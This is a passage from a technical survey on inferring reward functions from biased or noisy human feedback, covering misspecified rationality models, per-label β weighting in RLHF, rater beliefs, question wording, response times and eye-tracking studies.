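Chan and colleagues illustrate the finding with a driver. If she plans far ahead, she merges and stays in her lane whether she likes high speeds or low ones. If she is short-sighted and likes speed, she starts to overtake on the right, so her mistake reveals her preference. Random error can be informative in the same way. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 1 point and another prefers it by 3. If both are perfectly rational, they choose A every time, and their choices are identical. With β = 1, they choose A 73 and 95 per cent of the time, so the frequency of their errors shows how strongly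 each prefers A.

A learner can use those errors only if it already knows β and the person's behaviour depends on her preferences. The shopper who sees only one packet of peanuts does not meet the second condition.

No learner will have an exact model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one on this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted choice probabilities match the real ones and grows as the two differ more.

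The discouraging theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to push a lever. For any set of observations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the learner's model by less than that tolerance and whose observed actions are the ones she was most likely to take. Yet the squared error in the reward the learner infers for her is more than half the largest possible.

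In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She wants low numbers but greatly overvalues a narrow band of numbers next to 1. If she picks 1, the learner concludes that she wants high numbers. The band can be arbitrarily narrow, so her behaviour over the whole range hardly departs from the model. But narrowing the band also makes her less likely to pick a number inside it. Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the learner happened to observe.

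The encouraging theorem sets a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the human model

Here c is a positive number that reflects how sharply the person's choice probabilities respond to the reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit. The theorem requires a condition called log-concavity, which means roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a map of nine squares that breaks this condition, because going up is the best move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between.

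Hong and colleagues derive a limit for errors about how much a person discounts the future. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who showed that even the slightest such error removes any useful guarantee. However, the learner has less to find out in Hong and colleagues' setting, because they assume that the data determine a single answer and that log-concavity holds, whereas Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to estimate only one unknown number.

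In the gridworld experiments, the unknown number was the value of a distant goal. The simulated person could risk the route past the lava or settle for a nearer square worth 1 point, and 30 per cent of moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the unknown number was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward.

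Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of human models, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the network itself. The error in the learned reward fell as the model approached the network. This is good evidence that the encouraging theorem is relevant to real mistakes. But each model was a blend of the near-perfect pilot and the network, so every step in the series was guaranteed to bring the model closer to the true human. There is no such guarantee when a researcher adds a plausible but mistaken theory of bias.

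### Learning the bias from behaviour

A learner could infer the bias along with the reward instead of assuming a particular theory of the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choices alone cannot determine both, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for modest assumptions that would make the inference possible.

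Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and hands it in late. He may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The second explanation is implausible, but a learner that allows only for random error cannot rule it out.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks. It also isn't enough to identify the person's reward, because someone who always pursues the opposite of her reward is consistent too. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

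Their learner used a neural network to model the person's planning. Given a map and a reward function, the network predicted what she would do. The learner could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its predictions matched her behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

When some of the rewards were given, the learner trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. When none were given, it first trained the network to imitate 7,000 optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 biased demonstrations. The initial training on optimal planners was crucial.

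The maps were 14 squares by 14, and seven of the squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave extra weight to immediate rewards. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a planner would earn by following the inferred reward function. Averaged over all the simulated people, both ways of learning the bias scored higher than assuming the person was optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

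However, the network was a mediocre planner. When the simulated person was optimal, a learner with an exact model of her planning recovered rewards good enough to earn 98.1 per cent of the maximum. The two methods that used a learned network earned 86.9 and 86.2 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the size of the loss is probably out of date, but assumptions about how people plan are still needed.

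In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower problem, in which the learner knows what a driver wants and has to infer only what she tends to overlook. In their model, which uses a theory of attention from cognitive science, the driver forms a simplified picture of the road before setting off. Including an object may improve her plan, but each one takes effort to keep in mind. A bias for each type of object makes her more or less likely to include it, and she then plans perfectly for the road she has pictured.

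In the simplest simulated world, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the destination, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Driving on ice has no direct penalty, but the car slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one of two icy patches and avoids the other. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

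A standard learner assumes that the driver sees everything, so it can explain her driving on ice only as a liking for ice or as random error. Banerjee and colleagues gave a learner of this kind the true rewards for everything else, let it add a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and let it fit β, a rate of random choices and a discount rate. After 100 trips, its best-fitting model of her still drove more erratically than she did and sometimes missed the destination. The driver had used two icy patches between the cones about equally, while the model used one and mostly avoided the other.

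Banerjee and colleagues chose this road layout to show that the failure can happen, so their result can't be used to estimate how often it does. A researcher who checked the fit would have had some warning, because the false explanation fitted visibly worse than the true one. The peanut case gave no such warning, because the shopper's purchases fitted the false explanation perfectly.

To test whether the learner could recover the biases, they simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 layouts. The learner estimated the biases well for ice and cones but poorly for parked cars. The penalty for overlooking a parked car is so large that the benefit of noticing it usually outweighs any bias against noticing it. Drivers with quite different biases about parked cars therefore drive alike, and their trips provide little evidence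 of the difference.

In a second test, with 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, the learner recovered three biases about the movement of other cars. It needed only twelve minutes of driving from each simulated driver, but the study used the same theory of attention to generate the driving and to interpret it, and no human drivers took part. The theory also assumes that what a driver notices stays the same for the whole trip. Inferring the driver's goals as well would be harder, and Banerjee and colleagues leave that to future work.

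### One β for each kind of feedback

Keeping the Boltzmann formula and choosing a better β is much simpler. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argued that each kind of feedback should have its own β, because steering a robot through a task is harder than saying which of two attempts was better. They estimated β by giving a person a known reward function to pursue and measuring how reliably the person's feedback followed it.

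The simulations used maps of coloured squares, and the learner had to infer what each of four colours was worth. It first fitted β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. Regret was measured on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as moving at random.

When the simulated person was both short-sighted and too focused on the single best moment of a route, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1. Fitting β reduced it to 0.11, and giving the learner the exact biases reduced it to 0.05. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Fitting β did not help with optimism. For strongly optimistic people, no combination of β and reward function reproduced the behaviour well.

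Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. A learner with a high β treats every mistake as strong evidence about what the person wants. A low β makes the learner more cautious, and the true reward function remains among the best explanations of the person's choices even if she never errs.

In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons if the person was reliable, and less informative if not.

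A fitted β makes the learner's inferences less confident, but it cannot change which of two options the learner infers is better. Suppose the wrapper leads people to buy the flashy packet of peanuts 70 per cent of the time, so the log odds are 0.85. With β = 1, the learner infers that the flashy packet is better by 0.85 points. With β = 0.5, it infers a gap of 1.7. Any positive β puts the flashy packet ahead, because dividing the log odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign.

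With a lower β, the robot still becomes certain of something false about the shopper, but more slowly, which helps if other evidence arrives in time to correct the mistake.

A negative β would reverse the conclusion, but it would also reverse every other conclusion the learner drew with it. When the shopper sensibly chose fresh apples over bruised ones, the learner would infer a preference for bruised ones. Ghosal and colleagues considered only positive values. Using a separate β for each kind of feedback helps if one kind is biased and another isn't, because the sound evidence can then outweigh the biased evidence. But a reward model for a chat assistant often learns from comparisons alone, and a single β for comparisons gives the sound ones no more weight than the biased ones.

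### A β for each label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore give every label its own β. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (D − threshold)))

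With the settings used on the main dataset, k = 30 and a threshold of 0.4, β falls sharply from near 1 to near 0 around the threshold. It is 0.95 for a label with a 0.3 probability of bias and 0.002 for one with a probability of 0.6.

They tested the method on questions designed to provoke reasoning errors. The best known describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

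For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the correct or least biased answer with the answer that the bias favours. They then constructed the labels, marking the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one. They fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, and counted how often the trained model answered new questions correctly. The main dataset covered 29 biases and had 2,900 test questions.

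Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4 per cent of the test questions correctly. After training with β fixed at 1, it answered about 1.8 per cent correctly, so it had learned to give the biased answer nearly every time. With a separate β for each label, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly. The advantage held at other ratios of biased to correct labels:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each label |
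|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, and neither did a random value for each question. If a question's two answers start with equal scores, each label raises the score of its chosen answer in proportion to the label's β. The correct answer therefore ends with the higher score only if the β of its one label is larger than the sum of the three biased labels' βs, as when the correct label has a β of 0.95 and the biased labels have 0.002 each. A fixed value, or one random value per question, gives all four labels the same β, so the correct answer can't end with the higher score.

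The calculation also explains why Horter and colleagues got poor results when they let β depend only on how likely a question was to provoke bias. All the labels on a question then had the same β, so the biased majority again determined the result. On a smaller dataset, this version answered 9.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 9.9 per cent when β was fixed at 1. When β depended on the answer the person had chosen, the model answered 54.6 per cent correctly, though the test set had only 21 questions.

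Xing's formula also lets β vary, but only from one pair of answers to another, so it would not make the correct answer win here either. If β depends on which answer the person chose, the formula no longer models how people choose. Suppose the correct answer is better by 2 points, and β is 0.95 for a label that favours it and 0.05 for a label that favours the other. The formula then gives a probability of 0.87 that the person picks the correct answer and 0.48 that she picks the biased one, which add up to more than 1. In effect, β is a weight for how far to trust each label. The method can reverse a majority because the judge supplies information that the labels do not contain.

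### Where the judge gets its direction

The judge for the main dataset was another version of Mistral-7B, and for some biases it consistently misidentified the biased answer. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 annotated examples of each bias, reversing the judge's scores wherever the examples showed they were backwards. They also chose k and the threshold by how well these separated correct preferences from biased ones on a validation set. This is a small amount of outside information, but it determines which direction counts as an error, which choices alone could not do.

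After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2 per cent of pairs. Compared with a fixed β, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time.

A bad judge did not make the results worse, which Horter and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but the models trained with a fixed β were already wrong about 98 per cent of the time, so the results could hardly have got worse. In another check, they added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57 per cent, and the resulting weights still did slightly more good than harm. However, that check compared weights, not trained models. With three biased labels against one unbiased label, a slight advantage in weight would not put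 the correct answer ahead.

Their comparisons leave out an obvious alternative, discarding the human labels and training on the judge's verdicts. The judge assessed 82.2 per cent of pairs correctly, and the model trained on the reweighted labels answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly. These figures come from different tasks and questions, so they don't prove that the judge alone would do better, but they are a reason to ask how much the human labels contributed.

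Some evidence suggests that the method teaches more than the answers to one set of questions. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, also improved, from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent. Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, hardly changed. After training on the smaller dataset, Mistral-7B's score on anchoring questions from the larger one rose from 37.7 to 44.3 per cent, which is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

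No person gave any of the labels, and real feedback would be harder to correct. Every question had one answer marked as better and one chosen to show a named bias, and the judge's correction depended on knowing which bias to look for. A rater who compares two chat replies may favour length, a confident tone and a familiar format all at once, and the longer reply may also be the better one. Language models also pick up biases from human text and feedback, as Horter and colleagues point out. If the judge favours a confident tone as much as the rater did, it will give the rater's label a high β.

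## Experiments with people who give feedback

Experimenters who study real raters have no programmed reward function to check against, so they need another way to tell errors from preferences. Some tell people what to value, as in a game with stated points, and check whether their feedback matches. Others randomly vary a detail that doesn't affect which option is better and check whether people's judgements change with it.

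In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive language models' answers were and asked people to mark the errors. People were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. This weakens the case for avoiding biased preferences by asking raters about specific faults instead, even though marking errors sounds more objective than choosing a preferred answer.

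### Mistaken beliefs about the task

Feedback depends on what a person expects to happen as well as what she wants. If she avoids a safe shortcut because she thinks it is dangerous, a learner built on the assumption that she knows the shortcut is safe will infer that she prefers the longer route. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs change the feedback people give.

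In one experiment, 211 people planned routes for an elf called Elfie, all with the same goal of reaching a cookie without falling into holes. Each person saw either a grassy or an icy landscape, chosen at random, and read one of two messages, also chosen at random. One message said that the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe, and the other said that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the drop. People never saw Elfie move, so they could not learn whether the message was true.

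Participants then gave three kinds of feedback: they chose between two planned routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that stopped Elfie's plan and forced a new one, which is a version of an off switch. For each kind, the researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

The reassuring message lowered people's ratings of the danger by 1.3 standard deviations on grass and 0.9 on ice. In the researchers' analysis, its combined effects also moved people's feedback towards the stable-ground routes by about one standard deviation in both landscapes. The researchers detected no difference between the three kinds of feedback.

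Suppose the straight route takes 11 steps, ten of them beside holes, and a detour takes 15. The researchers' scoring deducts 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. On stable ground the straight route is therefore better by 4 points, and the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives a person who knows the ground is stable a 1.8 per cent chance of choosing the detour. But if she believes she has a one in three chance of slipping at each of the ten tiles, she puts her chance of crossing safely at less than 2 per cent, and she takes the detour. A learner that assumes she knows the ground is stable will favour a reward function that makes the detour more probable, such as one in which she dislikes edges or enjoys walking.

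Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the messages must have caused the change in feedback. It is less certain that they did so by changing beliefs. In the analysis, ratings of danger account for a little over half of the effect on grass and a third of it on ice. Some people may have taken the message as a hint about which route to choose, although the researchers worded it as a description of the ground to discourage that. Nearly all the participants were students or staff at one American university, and the messages were blunt, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to subtler misunderstandings.

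Giving each kind of feedback its own β relies on at least one kind being sound. The similarity across the three kinds weakens the case for this approach, because a false belief that shifts comparisons, corrections and interventions in the same direction leaves the learner with no sound kind to use.

People also have beliefs about the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same road, but in one the car drove faster and a small mistake would have been more dangerous. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

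People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed detectably from people who watched no video.

This evidence is weaker than Shaheen and colleagues' because it leaves out so much of the data. Of the 259 participants, 113 failed the quality checks, and the analysis counted only answers given with extreme confidence. If the crash video affected who passed the checks or how confident people felt, the remaining groups could differ for reasons other than their beliefs about the car.

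It is also debatable whether the people who had seen the crash were making a mistake. Dandekar and colleagues argue that a rater should take the system's abilities into account, because a route along a cliff is good only for a car that can follow it. They tested this in a simulated map with cliffs, where the system took random actions at a fixed rate. When half its actions were random, labels from a rater who assumed perfect control led to an average score of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for a rater who knew the true rate. But when a tenth of the actions were random, the rater who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the better system, with a score of 3.1 against 1.5.

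A rater can judge a clip by what happened in it or by what the system would learn from it, and which clip they prefer can depend on which criterion they use. The standard formula assumes one kind of judgement and provides no way to tell which kind the rater made.

### Changing the question instead of the learner

Most attempts to repair this mismatch change the learner's model of the human. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer, so that their choices would fit the model the learner already uses.

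"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" compares two main models of how people judge a clip. In the partial-return model, which Christiano and colleagues and most later researchers use, a person adds up the rewards within the clip. In the regret model, a person judges how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. If a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning, a person would rate it well under the partial-return model because winning is a good outcome, but poorly under the regret model because buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

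The experiments used a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the vehicle starts seven moves from its destination, so its best possible score is 50 − 7 = 43. In clip A, it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the destination.

Clip A earns −3 + 1 = −2 and clip B earns −3, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer A. But after clip A the vehicle is ten moves away and can earn at most 40 more, for a total of 38. Clip A's regret is 43 − 38 = 5 and clip B's is zero, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer B. If a person chooses B, a learner that assumes partial return will infer something false, perhaps that she dislikes coins.

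Everyone learned the scoring rules, which gave the researchers a known reward to check against. The researchers then tried to move people's choices towards one model or the other. In the first experiment they displayed each clip's total points or its regret next to the clip. In the second they taught people to calculate one of these quantities. In a follow-up they taught this in the delivery game but collected feedback in a different game about a spaceship. In the third they changed only the question. They asked which path people preferred in the neutral version, and which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making" in the others.

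| What the researchers changed | Target model | People in the changed and neutral groups | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the calculation | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Taught the calculation | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
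| Taught it in another game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in another game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not detectably | Yes |

Displaying the quantity worked in a test with a reasonable number of people, but nobody could do it in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find. The evidence for the practical methods comes from nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests compared individual judgements, but each trained person gave 50, and one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so a few unusual people could have produced some of these differences. The researchers also judged the improvements in the last column by eye, from graphs of how often the learned reward led to nearly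 optimal behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training did not transfer to the spaceship game because it exhausted people. Those who learned to calculate regret reported more trouble staying focused. There was also less room for improvement, since people without training already judged clips more by regret than by partial return. That result is evidence against the usual assumption that people judge clips by partial return.

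Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, vehicles could enter tunnels that sent them to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned. Their choices did not shift detectably towards this model of preference, but they did shift towards the regret model. Asking about better decision-making, which was meant to shift choices towards the regret model, had no detectable effect.

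### Whether this removes a bias or installs one

If people understand a question differently from the way the learner interprets their answers, a better question removes the misunderstanding. A person who prefers good decisions and a person who prefers good outcomes may want the same things from the vehicle, and the learner can recover what they want from either kind of answer if the kind is known. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their method as changing how people express a reward function, not the reward function itself.

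But the same method could also make people's answers fit the formula better while reflecting less of what they care about. If a company trained its raters always to choose the longer answer, a simple model would predict their choices almost perfectly, but the learned reward would be worthless. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that the feedback is better. The third row of the table shows a milder, real example. After people learned to add up the points, their choices fitted the partial-return model better, yet the learned rewards were worse. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of that model, since choices that follow it perfectly can still be compatible with the wrong reward function.

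The researchers could see that something had gone wrong in the delivery game because they had set the rewards, but with a chat assistant they would see only the better fit. They could partly check for the problem by showing raters the choices they made under each wording and asking which they stand by, although the answers could also depend on how that question is worded.

The experiments also don't show that any of these changes would reduce the effect of salience. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied which quantity people judged but did not address other departures from rationality. A rater who carefully considers whether a path reflects good decision-making may still look first at the brighter one. The distinction between the models hardly arises for most chat assistants, because the rater compares single answers rather than sequences of decisions.

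Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take a broader lesson from *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2026) by D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, which treats collecting feedback as a kind of survey design. On this view, a label is an answer to a particular question under particular conditions, and researchers shouldn't assume that it reveals a stable preference. Other studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite support this. Raters sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system, because they want to teach it a norm. Instructions such as "choose the more helpful answer" also leave raters wide discretion, and raters interpret them differently.

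Survey researchers' standard test of whether wording matters is to give two versions of a question to random halves of a sample and compare the answers. The experiment on rewording was a small test of this kind, and a company that collects feedback could run one at little cost. If the results differed, the company would know that at least one version wasn't measuring what it wanted, but it would still have to decide which.

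### What a slow choice can show

A label records which option a person chose but not how easily she chose it. Response times can partly indicate this, because people usually take longer to decide between options they find nearly equal. Recording them takes almost no effort and adds no work for the rater.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a way to use them. They assume that a person decides by the running tally of evidence described in the section on laboratory experiments, in a simple form without any effect of gaze. The tally moves at a rate equal to the difference in reward between the two options, plus random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold a on either side. Two formulas follow:

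probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × gap))

average decision time = a × tanh(a × gap) / gap

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale, so the approach keeps the usual assumption about choices and adds one about time. With a = 1, the formulas give the results below. The last column applies the researchers' formulas for the error in large samples to a single pair that people compare many times.

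| Gap in reward | Choices of the better option | Average decision time | Plain labels that one label with a time is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 7 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 190 |

The second row is hard to distinguish from the third using labels alone. Fifty choices in a row will all favour the better option 40 per cent of the time if the gap is 2, and almost always if it is 4. But the average decision takes about half as long with a gap of 4 as with a gap of 2. Response times therefore help most when nearly everyone makes the same choice, and add little when people are evenly split.

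The two formulas imply that, when a = 1, the gap equals the average choice divided by the average time, where a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. A learner could use this rule directly, but it would first need to estimate the average time for every pair, and any error in that estimate would pass straight into the reward. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this with a procedure in two stages. The learner first makes rough estimates of the rewards and the average times. It then chooses the rewards that make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

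(choice − (observed time − estimated time) × rough gap − new gap × estimated time)²

The middle term cancels the main effect of errors in the first stage. The remaining error depends on the product of those errors, so two errors of about 10 per cent contribute closer to 1 per cent. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the variance of the usual estimate grows exponentially with the size of the weights, while the variance of their estimate grows only linearly. For more general rewards, they show that their method learns about as fast as one given the true average response time for each pair. In their experiments, it consistently beat a method that used only choices.

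However, those experiments used no response times from people. The largest used images from a real dataset, but the researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as correct and simulated both the choices and the response times with the formulas above. The results show that the method works if people decide as the formulas describe. When raters compare text, much of the measured time is spent reading. A rater may spend two minutes reading a pair of answers and a few seconds deciding between them. The method requires an estimate of the time not spent deciding, although small errors in this estimate do little harm.

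Response times could even make a bias worse. The peanut shopper sees only the flashy packet, so she takes it immediately every time. If her average time is 0.25, the rule gives a gap of 1 / 0.25 = 4 points in favour of flashy packaging. The learner infers a strong preference from her speed, but she was fast because she had nothing to compare the packet with.

Response times also can't fully solve the problem of hidden differences. Suppose that limited attention slows the tally to a rate of β × gap. The close pair and the hidden error in the theory section then both give a rate of 0.2, so people will make the same choices about them in the same time. Response times can still reveal a rater who gives up early, because her low threshold makes her choices both quick and close to random.

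Xing recommends recording response times to distinguish close pairs from pairs whose differences are hard to spot, based on the reanalysis of judgements about tilted bars. In that experiment, though, pairs were hard mainly because the angles were close. None had a large difference that people could find only by careful checking, so the experiment could not test the case that matters most for AI feedback.

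### How much raters differ

The same data show that people vary widely in how reliably they detect a real difference. Xing fitted a curve for each of the 25 participants, relating their choices to the true difference between the bars. The slope of the curve, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. When one bar was a single step closer to the target angle, the least sensitive person would pick it about 61 per cent of the time and the most sensitive about 94 per cent. The sixfold range in slope reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention.

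Differences this large could cause the wrong ranking described in the theory section, at least in an extreme case. In that section's example, program A was worth 2 points, B 1 and C 0. Suppose the most sensitive person does all the comparisons of B with C, and the least sensitive does the others. They then choose A over B 61 per cent of the time, A over C 71 per cent and B over C 94 per cent. A's average win rate is 66.1 per cent and B's is 66.3, so a Bradley-Terry learner ranks B first, even though A is better and wins most of its comparisons with both B and C.

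A company could mostly prevent this by assigning pairs to raters at random. If it sends programs to experts and essays to everyone else, or lets raters choose their own tasks, the raters' sensitivity will vary with the material. But random assignment wouldn't help with differences that nearly everyone finds hard to see.

### Where raters look

Eye-tracking could give more detail than response times because it can show which option a person examined. In the tilted-bar data, when the true difference was the same, looking at one bar for one second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. That is about four-fifths of the effect of moving the bar a full step closer to the target. Xing points out that nobody controlled where people looked, and they may have looked longer at a bar because they were already leaning towards it.

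In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes during a task much closer to real feedback. Thirty people each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images, with the prompt on the screen, no time limit and no criteria for choosing. After each choice, they rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

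People took 11 seconds on average to choose an image. For most of that time they divided their gaze about evenly between the images. About a second before they pressed the key, their gaze began to shift towards the image they would choose, and by the time they decided, they were looking at it about 80 per cent of the time. This shift is the gaze cascade seen in the laboratory experiments, and it was about the same at every level of confidence.

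A statistical model could predict with 75 per cent accuracy which image a person chose, using records of her gaze. The last fixation, meaning the last place her eyes rested, gave 76 per cent accuracy on its own. Without it, accuracy fell to 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers tested the model on people whose data they had not used to fit it, so it had learned more than individual habits.

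Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude from the 68 per cent that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the decision, but their figures leave this in doubt. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds in 10.7 fixations, or about a fifth of a second each, so removing only the last fixation would leave most of the final second in the data. Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen image for 0.17 seconds longer than the other one. If the share of time they spent looking at it rose steadily from 50 to 80 per cent in the last second, that second alone could account for the difference. Much of the prediction may therefore come from people looking at an image they had nearly decided to choose.

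Where people looked first did not predict which image they chose. In Gwinn and colleagues' snack experiment, by contrast, training people to look to one side first slightly raised the chance that they would choose the snack there. A first glance may matter less when people have eleven seconds to look at both images. People chose the left image 50.1 per cent of the time. The researchers had placed the images at random, so a general preference for one side would have shown up in this figure. Individuals could still have favoured opposite sides. The order of presentation may also matter more for long answers, which take longer to compare than images.

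People also switched their gaze between the images more often when their confidence was low (0.38 times a second) than when it was high (0.31 times). A model using the number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent using response time and 55 per cent for always guessing the more common category. A learner could give less weight to labels that followed a lot of switching, much as Horter and colleagues lowered β for suspect labels. This would reduce the effect of hesitant guesses but not of confident mistakes. The shopper who sees one packet, for example, never looks back and forth, so her label would receive full weight.

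### Evidence of preference or source of bias

How a learner should use gaze data depends on whether looking at an answer makes people more likely to choose it, which is still unsettled. Suppose a rater looks at answer A for one second longer than at answer B, and the log odds of her choosing A are 0.6. A learner that treats the whole association in Xing's data as bias subtracts 0.91 and concludes that B is better by 0.31. But if two-thirds of the association arises because people look longer at what they already prefer, the learner should subtract only about 0.30, which leaves A ahead by 0.30. The ranking therefore depends on a fraction that nobody has measured for AI outputs, and the 0.91 itself comes from an experiment with tilted bars.

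Measuring the effect of attention on raters' choices would take an experiment that shifts their attention without changing the answers, as some of the snack experiments did. For instance, researchers could highlight a paragraph in one of two answers and count how many choices change. They would need to pick the paragraph at random, because Kunar and colleagues' experiments with number streams suggest that drawing attention to a weak passage would count against an answer. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded free viewing without trying to influence it.

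GazeReward, a method from 2025, gives a reward model the text of an answer along with predictions of how long a reader would look at each word. A separate model trained on eye-tracking data makes these predictions. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refines this method to account for how readers take in some of the text around the word they are looking at. In English, they see about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right.

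Lee and colleagues therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, in proportion to

exp(−distance² / (2 × width²))

with separate widths for the left and the right, which the reward model learns during training. In one setting it learned widths of 0.80 to the left and 3.47 to the right. Two places to the right, a token (a word or part of a word) then gets about 85 per cent of the weight of the one the reader is looking at. Two places to the left, it gets about 4 per cent.

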